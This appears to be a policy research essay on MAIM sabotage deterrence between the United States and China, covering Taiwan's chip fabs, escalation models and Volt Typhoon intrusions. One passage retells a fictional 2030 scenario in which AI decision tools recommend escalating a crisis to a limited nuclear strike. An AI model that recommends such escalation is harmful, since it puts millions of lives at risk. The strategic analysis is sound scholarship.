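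Johnson (2024), in *Revisiting the 'stability–instability paradox' in AI-enabled warfare*, distinguishes two versions of the paradox. In the "red-line model", the fear of nuclear war firmly limits the fighting, so a small attack carries a negligible risk of a nuclear one. In the "brinkmanship model", which Johnson favours, a small attack puts pressure on an opponent because it might escalate out of control. The economist Thomas Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance. MAIM draws on both versions. A state choosing a step on the escalation ladder must assume it can stop there, but the prospect of wider hostilities frightens its rival only if stopping is uncertain.

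Superintelligence complicates the paradox further, because some analysts fear it could end the nuclear stalemate by locating submarines or making missile defences nearly perfect. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such efforts, but they add that even unjustified fears of a first strike might make states quick to launch in a crisis. A government that thinks the stalemate makes sabotage safe could therefore also think it urgent, because the stalemate might end soon.

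Johnson illustrates the danger with two fictional wars over Taiwan in 2030. In one, a Taiwanese coast guard boat collides with an uncrewed Chinese vessel and sinks it at 6.30 in the morning. Both governments use AI systems to interpret military movements and recommend responses. The American system recommends a show of force, and Washington sends a bomber over the strait. The Chinese system treats a rise in American military communications as a sign of a coming attack and recommends striking first with conventional weapons. By 7.55 the American system is recommending a limited nuclear strike, and millions die in the exchange that follows.

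The other story begins with a Chinese invasion. Chinese drones that have lost contact with their controllers attack an American aircraft carrier, and the United States sends a bomber against the naval base on Hainan that houses China's nuclear-armed submarines. Washington intends a limited reply, but Beijing thinks the Americans are trying to destroy its nuclear deterrent. In response, it attacks American bases in Japan and Guam and detonates a nuclear device high above the sea near Hawaii as a warning.

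Johnson offers these stories as illustrations, not predictions, and neither involves sabotage of an AI project. The first also assumes that both countries put AI decision tools into their nuclear command networks, although several nations have recently given assurances that people will stay in control of nuclear launches. The second is more relevant to MAIM because its decisive mistake doesn't require AI. Chinese leaders care about the target for a different reason than the one American planners had for choosing it. The same could happen with a data centre that also served the PLA.

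The historical evidence is thin. Researchers have tested the paradox mostly on the United States and the Soviet Union and on India and Pakistan, and Johnson cites a warning that they tend to interpret those cases through the theory they are testing. Delaney notes that nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major direct wars with each other. This could be because the upper limit is real, or because governments doubted it and were careful.

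### What a Taiwan crisis changes

Few of these writers connect sabotage with Taiwan. Arnold, Mazarr, and Wildeford and Delaney do not discuss the island in the pieces described here, and the wars Johnson describes begin for reasons other than sabotage. Delaney makes the connection only in a parenthesis in a separate piece, writing that if fighting had already broken out over Taiwan, attacks on American soil to damage AI infrastructure would "seem less outlandish".

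Delaney's estimates help to show why this matters. The review breaks MAIM into three claims and gives each a probability, assuming that the claims before it are true:

| Claim | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose almost all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | 70% |
| China's sabotage delays American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

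Multiplying the three estimates gives about a 25% chance that MAIM works as described. The same figures imply about a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China sabotages American AI and the United States does not back down, though Delaney does not calculate this. Fighting over Taiwan would probably raise the second estimate. It would probably lower the third, because a concession on AI would look like a concession in the war. If, for illustration, the second rose to 80% and the third fell to 40%, the chance of MAIM working would fall to 22%, while the chance that China sabotages and the United States does not back down would double to 34%. Delaney points out that China might hold back if it expected a fierce response, which would limit the rise in the second estimate.

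A Taiwan crisis would also make the charge of coercion harder to answer. In peacetime, a saboteur can at least argue that it only wants to prevent a bid for dominance. With Chinese ships around Taiwan, disabling an American AI project might also help China win, so American officials would have good reason to reject that explanation even if it were true.

Sabotage during a Taiwan crisis could be blamed on the wrong country. Wildeford and Delaney worry that advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style and communications, leaving the victim unsure whom to blame. An unsigned reply beneath their article objects that a missile strike on an AI project would have an obvious author. During a Taiwan crisis, China would seem the obvious author of covert sabotage against American AI too. Yet Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to carry it out, because Russia cannot otherwise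 compete. A Russian operation during the crisis could therefore bring American retaliation against China.

Undetected sabotage could also lead to war. Rendall and colleagues warn that a government might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had compromised its systems, and that two countries might go to war with both expecting to win. If China had secretly weakened an AI system that American commanders relied on, only Beijing would know that the balance had shifted. Secrecy makes sabotage less provocative in peacetime, but in a confrontation it would give Washington less reason to be cautious.

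A crisis would do little to strengthen the other arguments. Algorithms are hard to observe with or without a blockade, although officials would have less time during one to check what they had heard. A blockade would not change how many backups a project keeps, and a few weeks of military pressure would not settle whether an AI lead can become decisive. Besides the narrow gap between the two countries, Wildeford and Delaney give two reasons to doubt that it can: China could probably steal American models, and it could probably protect its nuclear forces well enough to retaliate. If Chinese leaders share these doubts, they have much less reason to attack an American data centre to stop superintelligence, though they might still attack one to win a war over Taiwan.

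## The case that attacks over AI are unlikely and resilience matters more

Several researchers, most of them at RAND, doubt that a government will ever badly want to disable its rival's AI project, though defenders and critics of MAIM both expect this to happen at some point. The researchers think leaders would attack only if they held several beliefs that rarely occur together, and they want policy to make that combination even rarer.

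Karl Mueller, one of the RAND critics of MAIM, argues in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), that the AI race would cause a war only if it gave leaders a motive to use force and deterrence then failed. States have always had plenty of motives, yet wars between them are rare, particularly in the past 80 years. Mueller sees no clear reason why deterrence should work less well in disputes over AI, unless leaders come to think that AI has made the world much more dangerous. He does worry that desperate leaders might not be deterred. Japan went to war in 1941 because its leaders thought the status quo was worse than war, and Chinese leaders might feel the same way if they expected a decisive defeat in the race to AGI.

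### What would make leaders attack

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examined three scenarios for a preventive war over AGI and judged the probability of war low in absolute terms. The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps that judgement. Its framework, quoted in Clark (2025), *Import AI 430*, has four variables: the shift in power that leaders expect, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway. The odds of an attack are highest if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first country's lead to last.

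A government has little reason to start a war over a small loss of influence, so the expected shift in power has to be large. James Fearon, in the same collection as Mueller, argues that AGI would not shift power that much between nuclear states. Invading a country with well-protected nuclear forces would remain extremely difficult however good the invader's weapons were, and the country could respond to threats on important matters by raising the risk of nuclear war. Fearon points out that a superb arms industry would not enable a country to coerce even North Korea.

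This is less reassuring about Taiwan, because nuclear weapons protect mainland China from conquest but do not give Beijing the island. If American AI became very good at finding and sinking an invasion fleet, it could make unification by force impossible, even if it posed no danger to the Chinese state. Chinese leaders who were already considering war might therefore see an AI advantage far short of superintelligence as a dangerous shift.

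A country that has fallen behind can also hope to catch up if AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces. Mueller did not expect AGI before the 2030s and assumed it would then take more than a few years to integrate into economies and militaries. Coding agents now do so much of the engineering at AI companies that AGI may arrive sooner than that, but a navy would still have to buy, install and practise with whatever the new systems designed. Mazarr also expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so neither country would face a single moment of defeat.

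If China's leaders were planning to blockade Taiwan this year, they would have little to fear from an AI system that might reach the US Navy in five years. They might decide to fight over Taiwan before the system arrived, but that preventive war would target the island, and they might not attack the data centre developing the system at all.

An attack must also have a good chance of working. In peacetime, that means holding the rival back long enough to change who leads, and Mueller thinks the size and diversity of the American AI industry already make it hard to attack effectively. In a war over Taiwan, a shorter disruption could be enough. Losing some computing power for three weeks would hardly affect the race to AGI, but it could matter a great deal if American commanders were using those computers to track ships. Mueller notes in a footnote that either power might attack the other's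 AI sector during such a war to coerce it or weaken its forces. Burdette and Demelash's low probability is for a preventive war over AGI, so it does not cover this kind of attack.

How much an attacker stands to lose depends mostly on how the victim responds. Burdette and Demelash write that leaders might "roll the iron dice" if they believed that AGI would leave them at the mercy of enemies bent on their destruction, and that they could prevent this by force without setting off a general war. A Taiwan crisis could raise or lower the expected losses. While Beijing's plan still depended on keeping the United States out of the fighting, attacking American data centres would be a very serious mistake, because it could bring the United States in. Once American forces had joined the fighting, China would have much less to lose. The danger to AI projects might therefore be fairly low during a quarantine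 and rise sharply after the first clash between Chinese and American forces.

Mueller adds that attacks on AI can require unusually few resources. Defences discourage an attacker by reducing the chance of success, but even a small chance may be worth taking if the attacker has little to lose. An invader risks losing an expensive fleet, whereas a hacker whose attempt fails may lose only some staff time and a method of access. Deterrence should therefore work best against large attacks and worst against small, deniable ones, and Mueller warns that even smaller incidents can grow into a small war.

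Taiwan probably has its strongest effect on the last variable, the belief that conflict is inevitable. Burdette and Demelash count the fear that a rival will make excessive demands once it is stronger as part of this belief. Unlike most countries, China and the United States already have specific demands to fear. Beijing might expect a stronger United States to support Taiwan's formal independence, and Washington might expect a stronger China to insist on taking the island. The meetings between Trump and Xi in 2026 may have made conflict seem less certain to both governments, but a blockade of Taiwan would quickly reverse that.

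A crisis could greatly weaken the argument that attacks are unlikely because they require a rare combination of beliefs. Suppose that leaders would attack only if they expected a large and rapid shift in power, thought an attack would work, thought they could bear the consequences and regarded conflict as inevitable. If each belief had an even chance and they were independent, leaders would hold all four one time in 16. If a crisis over Taiwan made conflict seem inevitable, the figure would rise to one in eight. If leaders also came to believe they could bear the consequences, it would be one in four. These numbers are only illustrative, but the beliefs are unlikely to be independent in a crisis, so an estimate made for ordinary times could be much too low.

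### Who would attack, and how

Burdette and Demelash also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. MAIM mainly concerns the second case, in which a country that is behind sabotages the leader. If the United States reached AGI first, an American attack on Chinese projects would therefore be more likely than a Chinese attack on American ones. Beijing might also have good reasons not to sabotage American projects. Mueller suggests that China could let the United States pay for the pioneering work, steal what it could, and rely on using the technology more effectively. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control and use an AGI built by a private company.

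The low estimate is for war, though, and most steps on the MAIM ladder are milder than war. Delaney's estimates imply a 42% chance (0.7 × 0.6) that Chinese sabotage would seriously delay American AI if the United States were heading for superintelligence on its own. Delaney and the RAND researchers could both be right, because rivals already routinely launch cyberattacks on each other, but not missile strikes. If so, the case that attacks are unlikely is strongest for missile strikes and weakest for covert sabotage, which could still lead to escalation.

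RAND's game-theoretic paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* is less optimistic still. It begins with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China each do better by acting against the other, whatever the other does, although both would do better by cooperating. Cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Adding "wonder weapons", preemptive strikes and repeated play to the model increases the competitive pressure, even though repetition often helps players to cooperate. But sabotage is the better choice only if a country gains more by slowing its rival than it loses through retaliation, and Mueller argues that leaders usually fear the retaliation more.

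No country has yet had to make this choice about AGI, so researchers have also watched people make it in games. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams usually play governments such as China and the United States and companies such as OpenAI, in sessions of four to five hours (Axios, *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game*, 2025). The companies generally sided with their own governments, and the race often ended with the losing bloc using military action to stop the winner from deploying its most advanced AI.

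Players also used military force earlier in the game, mostly over Taiwan, which sometimes disrupted the chip supply. The facilitators nevertheless concluded that Taiwan was "not determinative". These disruptions slowed AI progress and made relations less stable but did not stop the race. Espionage was far more routine, and the theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets was among the most common events in the games.

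In these games, the side that was behind used force, whereas Burdette and Demelash think a state defending its monopoly is more likely to attack. The games are weak evidence against their view, because the findings come from what three senior facilitators recalled when an outside specialist questioned them, and one purpose of the exercise is to make players aware of catastrophic risks from AI. Players who have only an afternoon to finish the race and no country at stake may also be more willing to fight than a real government. Still, running the games made the facilitators much more worried about a direct military conflict over AI. They came to regard an agreement protecting the autonomy of both democratic and non-democratic governments as critical to a good outcome.

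### Two alternatives to sabotage threats

If an attack depends on what leaders believe, a government can try to change those beliefs. Under the approach Frelinger and Mueller call "AGI Rideout", the United States would make its AI industry better able to survive attacks and develop ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons. It would not put winning the race above everything else, or try to slow the race down. The aim is to avoid disaster whichever country reaches AGI first, and to keep as many options open as possible afterwards. Leaders who expected their country to survive coming second would have less reason to attack the front runner.

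In a Taiwan crisis, the counter-weapons might matter as much as the sturdier data centres. If American planners could counter a new Chinese drone or cyber weapon within weeks, they would have less need to disable the AI project that designed it. *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an unsigned online review, says that Frelinger and Mueller propose a new response agency and a national intelligence centre for AI to speed up the development of such countermeasures. The review argues that new bureaucracies are unlikely to make anything faster. It also argues that a rapidly self-improving AI might advance too quickly for any countermeasure to work, in which case resilience during the transition would only postpone defeat.

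Mazarr calls a similar proposal "Resilient Equilibrium". The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Washington would use new AI capabilities with restraint, so as not to seem intent on subjugating anyone, while watching foreign AI programmes closely and continuing to invest so that it never fell far behind. Mazarr puts most weight on resilience, which goes well beyond protecting data centres to include stronger cybersecurity, protected infrastructure, disaster recovery plans and practice in working with damaged systems. A later RAND (2026) paper gives a reason to fund this even if China never attacks, which is that accidents and misuse may become a regular result of using advanced AI.

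Mazarr concedes that the promises would not remove distrust by themselves. They would be especially hard to believe during a confrontation over Taiwan, when each government would be preparing to end a peace much older than the promises. Backup power and spare computing capacity would still work, and they would give officials time. A government that can restore an important service within hours does not have to decide that night whether China caused the failure.

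Mazarr argues that intelligence about a rival's AI could hardly be good enough to justify an attack, but intelligence can still guide defensive measures, because a government needs much less certainty to patch its networks than to start a war. If it adds a backup generator because it wrongly suspects an attack, it has only wasted some money.

Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, observes that teaching leaders how powerful AI might become could make them more willing to attack a rival to stop it. Mueller advises the leading country not to oversell AGI's military potential, but admits that companies seeking investment have strong reasons to oversell it. MAIM, however, depends on leaders taking superintelligence seriously, so Delaney lists making China more concerned about the race as one policy that a MAIM supporter might favour.

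### Whether resilience would look like a bid for dominance

Hendrycks and Khoja expect a heavily hardened and secretive race to cause "panic and uncontrolled escalation". The unsigned review also warns that Beijing could see American hardening as preparation for a breakout, or as a sign that Washington expects a confrontation.

Mueller accepts that a country cannot fully protect its AI projects and also leave them vulnerable to reassure its rival. But he thinks most protective measures need not frighten anyone, because they add little offensive power. This does not fully answer the objection, because a buried data centre that added nothing to American firepower could still alarm Beijing by removing a way to stop the work inside.

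How much that loss would matter depends on whether Chinese leaders are counting on sabotage. Mazarr reports that most accounts of official Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition, in which applying AI matters as much as having the best model, and find no sign that Chinese leaders expect a strategic defeat soon. If that is right, hardening now would take away an option that Beijing does not value much. Hardening would be more provocative later if Chinese leaders came to share Hendrycks and Khoja's view of superintelligence.

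The kind of protection also matters. Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, so that AGI development does not depend on a few vulnerable sites. Mazarr would also hide parts of the AI infrastructure, which is hard to reconcile with his promise of transparency. Spare capacity can be useful even when rivals can see it, but a hidden site gives a nervous rival something to search for. Both kinds of protection cost money, and Mueller notes that the owner pays most of it in advance, that an attacker can look for whatever remains unprotected, and that private companies may resist measures that make them less efficient.

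They would also need to start early. A programme that had spent years strengthening power grids, hospitals and data centres would be much easier to explain to Beijing than new blast walls built around a single AI site in the same week that Chinese ships surrounded Taiwan.

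## Taiwan's chip fabs and server plants as targets

However well the United States protects its data centres, they will need new chips, and most of the best ones come from Taiwan, so it is hard to keep a campaign against American AI separate from the dispute over the island. A hacker could spoil a training run in Texas without affecting anyone in Taiwan, but if China wanted to do physical damage to American AI, Taiwanese factories would be the easiest targets to reach.

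The risk that sabotage would target Taiwan comes mostly from China. A Chinese AI project's data centres and domestic chip suppliers are on the mainland, where an American attack would carry dangers of its own. The United States can also restrict China's supply of Taiwanese chips by law, as it has done for years. China would need force or covert tampering to restrict the American supply.

### What Taiwan makes

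TSMC fabricates about 90% of the world's advanced chips, according to Epoch AI, a research group. Business Sweden's *Taiwan’s Leadership in the Global AI Supply Chain Stays Firm* puts Taiwan's share at more than 90% of advanced chips, more than 90% of AI servers and about 80% of all servers. The server figures probably overstate what an attack on the island could stop, because they seem to include everything made by companies such as Foxconn and Quanta, which also have factories abroad. But server factories in places such as Mexico would be of little use without chips from Taiwan.

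Before AI processors go from the fab to the server factory, they undergo advanced packaging, in which TSMC mounts each processor next to stacks of fast memory so that data can move quickly between them. TSMC calls its main method CoWoS. The Taiwanese broadcaster TVBS News reports that packaging now limits the supply of AI chips more than fabrication does, and that Nvidia takes more than half of this year's CoWoS output. TSMC has raised its target for CoWoS capacity to 125,000 wafers a month, according to Zeng (2026) of the market research firm IDC. Much of the new capacity will also be in Taiwan. *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* (Qin and Yang, 2026) describes a site there that is becoming one of the largest packaging bases in the world.

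### How far Arizona has got

TSMC is also building in Phoenix, Arizona, where it has committed $265 billion. The plan includes 12 fabs and packaging plants, according to the US Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026). Most of them are years from producing anything, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) and Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026).

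| Arizona plant | Status |
|---|---|
| First fab | Volume production of 4 nm chips since late 2024 |
| Second fab | Building complete; volume production of 3 nm chips due in the second half of 2027 |
| Third fab | Equipment due in September 2027; 2 nm production by the end of the decade |
| Fourth fab | Site preparation under way in July 2026 |
| Fifth fab | Construction began on 4 December 2026; no production date |
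| First packaging plant | Early construction |

The first fab is a success. Its share of usable chips is comparable to that of TSMC's Taiwanese plants, according to the City of Phoenix, and Apple expects more than 100 million chips from it this year. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026) reports that TSMC has also moved production at the second fab up from 2028 because its American customers wanted chips sooner. But the newest AI processors need the 3 nm process, and much work remains after the building is finished before a fab can supply them. TSMC has to install the equipment and get it to produce good chips consistently, and each customer then has to test its own designs on the new line.

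Packaging is further behind. TSMC's two Arizona packaging plants should open by 2028, according to Electronics360's *TSMC to build 5 more Arizona fabs* (2026). Until they open, even chips made in American fabs may have to cross the Pacific for packaging. Trump expects the United States to have half of the chip manufacturing business by the end of his term in 2029. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, the Arizona plants probably won't make a meaningful difference before the AI competition reaches a decisive stage, partly because labour and water are scarce.

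### The easiest targets to reach

Taiwan is about 130 kilometres from mainland China at the narrowest point of the strait, well within range of China's conventional missiles. American data centres are thousands of kilometres away, and Delaney warned that Americans might mistake a missile aimed at one for a nuclear attack. A strike on a Taiwanese fab would avoid that risk and would not kill anyone on American soil. Chinese planners who wanted to slow American AI by physical means might therefore see it as the more restrained choice.

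Few people in Taipei or Washington would see a missile strike on a fab as mere sabotage. It would be an act of war against Taiwan, whatever Beijing said about its purpose, and an invasion might well begin with missiles too. If Beijing called the attack an internal matter, that would reinforce the impression that it was trying to take control of Taiwan. American leaders would have to decide within hours whether to defend Taiwan and could hardly wait to find out whether China meant to stop at the chip industry.

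China could also cut off the supply without damaging a fab. A blockade would strand finished chips and servers on the island and keep out the fuel and materials that the factories need. Unlike a missile strike, it is reversible, so Beijing could offer to lift it in return for concessions. The forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* suggests that the United States might then loosen its export controls or even give China access to TSMC's technology. For a government that wants to bargain about AI, a blockade is a more useful threat than destroying the fabs, though it would still mean using armed force against Taiwan.

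Covert tampering with the fabs would be less visible. Hendrycks and colleagues class it as covert sabotage, alongside tampering with model weights and training data, only one step above espionage on their escalation ladder. They rank actions by method, not location, so the ladder doesn't show that this kind of sabotage would usually have to happen in Taiwan. Its effects would also be harder to limit than those of a spoiled training run, because TSMC makes chips for more than 500 companies. An operation against one American AI project might also delay phones, cars and medical equipment. If TSMC discovered the tampering, people in Taipei would immediately suspect Beijing and might fear that other parts of the island's infrastructure were compromised.

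Hendrycks and Khoja describe the supply chains for the best AI hardware as so fragile that powerful states could block them for months or years. The most fragile part of the supply chain for American AI is in Taiwan. This vulnerability supports the claim that China could stop an American project, but not that it could do so without a wider conflict.

The domestic chipmaking that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend as a matter of economic security would gradually make Taiwan's plants less important as targets. A Chinese official who had accepted the logic of MAIM might see it as weakening deterrence, because every fab that moves from Taiwan to Arizona is one fewer that China can reach. The proposal warns states against hardening their data centres for much the same reason. An American chip industry is easier to justify than a buried data centre, since it also supplies ordinary companies, but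 both make an American bid for dominance harder to stop.

### The argument that China's opportunity is closing

People in Taiwan have long hoped that the world's need for its chips would discourage an attack, an idea known as the silicon shield. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan’s Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, argue that competition over AI may have reversed the effect. American export controls have cut China off from the best Taiwanese chips, so China has less to lose if production stops. The American lead in AI is narrow and depends on those chips. If Chinese leaders decided that the United States was close to a breakthrough and that their own approach was failing, stopping the supply from Taiwan would be one way to slow American progress.

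A Chinese government that thought it might eventually have to act would have a reason to do so early, because an attack on Taiwan's fabs would hurt American AI badly now but less once fabs in Arizona could meet more of the demand. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick did not expect the United States to gain meaningful independence from Taiwan's chip industry before 2030. They added that political dates fall within the same few years. Xi's deadline for the PLA is 2027, the Communist Party holds a congress late that year that may be Xi's last as leader, and both Taiwan and the United States elect presidents in 2028.

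TSMC has since enlarged its Arizona plans and brought the second fab forward. If the argument is right, this progress is reassuring in the long run but leaves Beijing less time in which an attack would be useful. Even an announcement about the Arizona plants could make Chinese leaders think they have less time. But they would have to guess how soon several unfinished plants would start production, and the delays common in chipmaking give them a reason to wait.

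Powers-Riggs and Bresnick write that politics will remain Beijing's most important consideration on Taiwan. Xi also has reasons to avoid a war soon, including a weak economy and doubts about an army with little combat experience and recent corruption scandals. Chinese leaders may also think that American companies exaggerate how close they are to AGI. AI is at most an additional incentive for war, and a strong one only if Beijing believes that it is falling irrevocably behind.

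The Council on Foreign Relations article gives two reasons to doubt that Beijing believes this. First, Chinese AI seems to be catching up. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model good enough to alarm Washington and Silicon Valley. China has less need to deprive its rival of chips if it can nearly keep pace without the best ones. Second, the proposal to stop Chinese firms from using foreign fabs would make little sense if Xi wanted Taiwan for its chip industry. That is good evidence against a plan to capture the fabs, but much weaker evidence against one to deprive the United States of them.

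### Destroying the fabs to keep them from China

The fabs might also face threats from their own defenders. In *Broken Nest*, an article in the US Army War College's journal, McKinney and Harris (2021) think that China could probably conquer Taiwan even if the United States intervened. A Chinese analyst with navy connections told them that the PLA aimed to succeed within 14 hours and expected American and Japanese forces to need 24 hours to respond. If China could win, threatening to defeat an invasion is no longer credible, so McKinney and Harris propose to deter China by making Taiwan not worth conquering.

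Cliff (2022), in a podcast also titled *Broken Nest*, says the most important part of the plan is destroying TSMC's facilities. Taiwan would also prepare to evacuate its chip engineers to the United States and develop the means to attack the mainland's chip industry. The United States and its allies would add economic sanctions. Washington would also assure Beijing that it did not seek Taiwanese independence, to make peace more attractive.

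Eric Chan of the US Air Force replied that the loss of the chip industry would be minor compared with the other losses from a war, and Cliff agrees. China exports more than $600 billion of goods a year to the United States and Japan, and a war would probably end most of that trade whether or not the fabs survived. Cliff adds that Taiwan's value to Beijing is almost entirely symbolic, so nobody can calculate how much loss Chinese leaders would accept to gain it. He still sees some merit in the proposal, because any additional loss might help deter an invasion, but he would not rely on it.

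The threat is also hard to believe, because carrying it out would ruin Taiwan's economy. The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* notes that the Taiwanese military needs advanced chips for its missiles, and argues that a chip embargo against China would be better. In a report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, Yadav and Reason think destroying the fabs could damage Taiwanese morale and give the United States less reason to fight for the island. If Washington recommended destroying them, people in Taiwan might conclude that American help was not coming.

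Yadav and Reason find it more plausible that Taiwan would quietly disable some essential equipment. Taiwan might not need to do much, because the fabs depend on foreign machines that need constant maintenance and on engineers who might refuse to work for an occupier. Chen Ming-tong, then head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau, compared TSMC to a golden hen and said that in Chinese hands "it won't be able to lay golden eggs".

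Taiwan might not be the one to decide whether its chip fabs are destroyed. Elbridge Colby, whom Trump nominated as under secretary of defense for policy, has called destroying TSMC imperative if China tries to capture it, and does not think the task should be left to Taiwan's government or military, according to Tom's Hardware. Beijing therefore has to consider that American forces might destroy the fabs.

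McKinney and Harris wrote before AI became central to the rivalry, and their threat to destroy the fabs works only against a government that wants them intact. If Beijing's aim were to cut off the supply of chips to American AI companies, destroying the fabs would serve that aim. The threat might then make an invasion slightly more attractive, because China could expect American AI to be set back whether or not the invasion succeeded. The threat could deter China if it wanted to use TSMC for its own AI projects, but China's efforts to do without TSMC make that the least likely motive.

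Plans to destroy Taiwan's fabs could also make a crisis harder to interpret. If a fab stopped working while Chinese ships surrounded the island, China might have sabotaged it, Taiwan or the United States might have disabled it to keep China from using it, or the power might have failed. Evacuating TSMC's engineers would be a sensible precaution if war seemed likely, but Beijing could take it as a sign that Washington had already decided to fight.

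### How much time an attack would buy

An attack on the fabs would not switch off any AI system, because chips already in American data centres would keep working. New chips would also keep arriving for a while. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes the processors about 16 weeks before the finished chips ship, and packages them about eight weeks before. Shipments could continue for roughly four months if only the fabs stopped, or about two if the packaging plants stopped too. A blockade would cut off supply sooner, because chips already made could not leave Taiwan.

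How long the shortage would last is very uncertain. The forum post cites one estimate that other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and another that world microprocessor production might fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. Suppose American computing power would normally double every year, and new chips kept arriving for four months after the attack, then stopped until month 20. The United States would then be 16 months behind schedule, with about 40% of the computing power it would otherwise have had. Production in Arizona and at Intel and Samsung would reduce the loss, and a longer recovery would increase it.

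A 16-month delay could matter a lot in a race where the two countries are only months apart. But it would affect some projects more than others. AI companies use many of their chips to serve customers, and in an emergency they could shift more of them to research. If a company normally devoted half of its chips to research, switching the rest over would double its computing power for research without any new chips. The US government could also direct chips from other companies to the leading project.

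Destroying the fabs would therefore be a poor way to stop an intelligence recursion that had already begun, even though such a recursion is the main activity that Hendrycks and colleagues want to deter. The project would already have its chips, and it might reach superintelligence within months on the projections that Hendrycks and Khoja prefer. To have much effect, China would have to attack well before the recursion started, when it would be hardest to know whether there was anything to stop. A cyberattack on the project itself would be faster and more precise, and it would not require attacking Taiwan.

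China would suffer from the loss too. It assembles much of the world's electronics and needs large numbers of Taiwanese chips to do so. Its own AI chips are still worse than the best foreign ones and, as Powers-Riggs and Bresnick note, hard to produce in quantity because of export controls on chipmaking machines. In a war the United States would also stop selling chips to China and try harder to prevent smuggling.

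Hendrycks and colleagues nevertheless expect an invasion to damage Western AI much more than Chinese AI, because China has invested heavily in its own chip industry. They think an invasion could even give China a decisive advantage. By MAIM's reasoning, it might then count as a bid for dominance in AI, which would give Washington a reason to sabotage Chinese projects even if Beijing had invaded for purely political reasons.

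The forum post expresses less certainty that China would come out ahead. The United States would start with more chips and keep its domestic fabs, while China would keep its own production unless someone attacked it. The outcome would then depend on which country could increase production faster. China's prospects are probably best before the second Arizona fab and the packaging plants open, which fits the idea that its opportunity is closing. But if China also disabled the American fabs, the United States would probably retaliate against Chinese ones. Both countries would then have to rely largely on their existing chips, and the United States has more.

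## Hacked infrastructure that serves both AI and the military

A cyberattack could set back an American AI project without touching Taiwan's fabs. But the attackers would usually need to gain hidden access to the target's networks in advance, and the defenders might find it months or years before it was used. If American investigators found Chinese hackers inside a power company that supplied both a data centre and a naval base, they would have to decide whether China was preparing to sabotage AI or to fight a war.

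### Why access looks the same whatever it is for

Hackers preparing to disrupt a power company do much the same things whatever their purpose. They find a way in, learn how the network is arranged, work towards the systems that control the equipment and make sure they can return. Their purpose affects their behaviour mostly at the end, when they choose what to switch off and when. Their government may not have a purpose in mind yet, because it can collect access that might be useful and decide later how to use it.

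Espionage can look similar to preparation for sabotage. In August 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA 2025) and its partners warned that Chinese state hackers were keeping long-term access to critical infrastructure in many countries in order to spy. The activity overlapped with that of Salt Typhoon, a group that had broken into American telephone companies. HSToday's *Joint Advisory Details Chinese State-Sponsored Hacking of Critical Infrastructure* lists telecommunications, transport, hotels and military networks among the targets. Years of access to a network are therefore poor evidence that hackers plan to damage it.

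Defenders also can't tell from an intrusion's location whether the hackers are targeting AI or the military, because data centres and military bases often have the same suppliers. Most American bases buy electricity from civilian utilities and use commercial telecoms lines, since building separate systems would be very expensive. Northern Virginia has both the Pentagon and the world's largest cluster of data centres. A single building can also serve both uses, because the Pentagon buys cloud computing from companies that also run AI models. The exception would be a remote data centre with its own generators, since hackers who broke into those generators would probably be targeting the data centre.

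### Volt Typhoon

The best-documented case is Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government attributes to the Chinese state. In February 2024, CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the FBI confirmed that the group had broken into several critical infrastructure organizations, mainly in communications, energy, transport and water. The victims were in the mainland United States and its territories, including Guam, which has major American bases. According to CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, the hackers had kept access to some networks for at least five years, which would put the earliest break-ins in 2019 or before. However, *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) dates the campaign from mid-2021.

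The agencies concluded with high confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt physical equipment. Its choice of targets did not fit ordinary espionage, and after breaking in it did little except explore the network and renew its stolen passwords. In one case the hackers had reached a control system and could have moved to a second. Some victims were small organizations that provided essential services to larger ones or to important places.

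The agencies did not name Taiwan, but they expected China to use this access in "a major crisis or conflict with the United States". The link to Taiwan is partly geographic. Microsoft judged in 2023, with medium confidence, that the group wanted to be able to cut communications between the United States and Asia during a crisis. The Record's *Researchers warn Volt Typhoon still embedded in US utilities* reports that investigators also found the hackers in infrastructure near American bases, where an attack could slow the movement of forces. Bamber and Shelley's study describes preparations to disrupt vital services if a conflict broke out over Taiwan.

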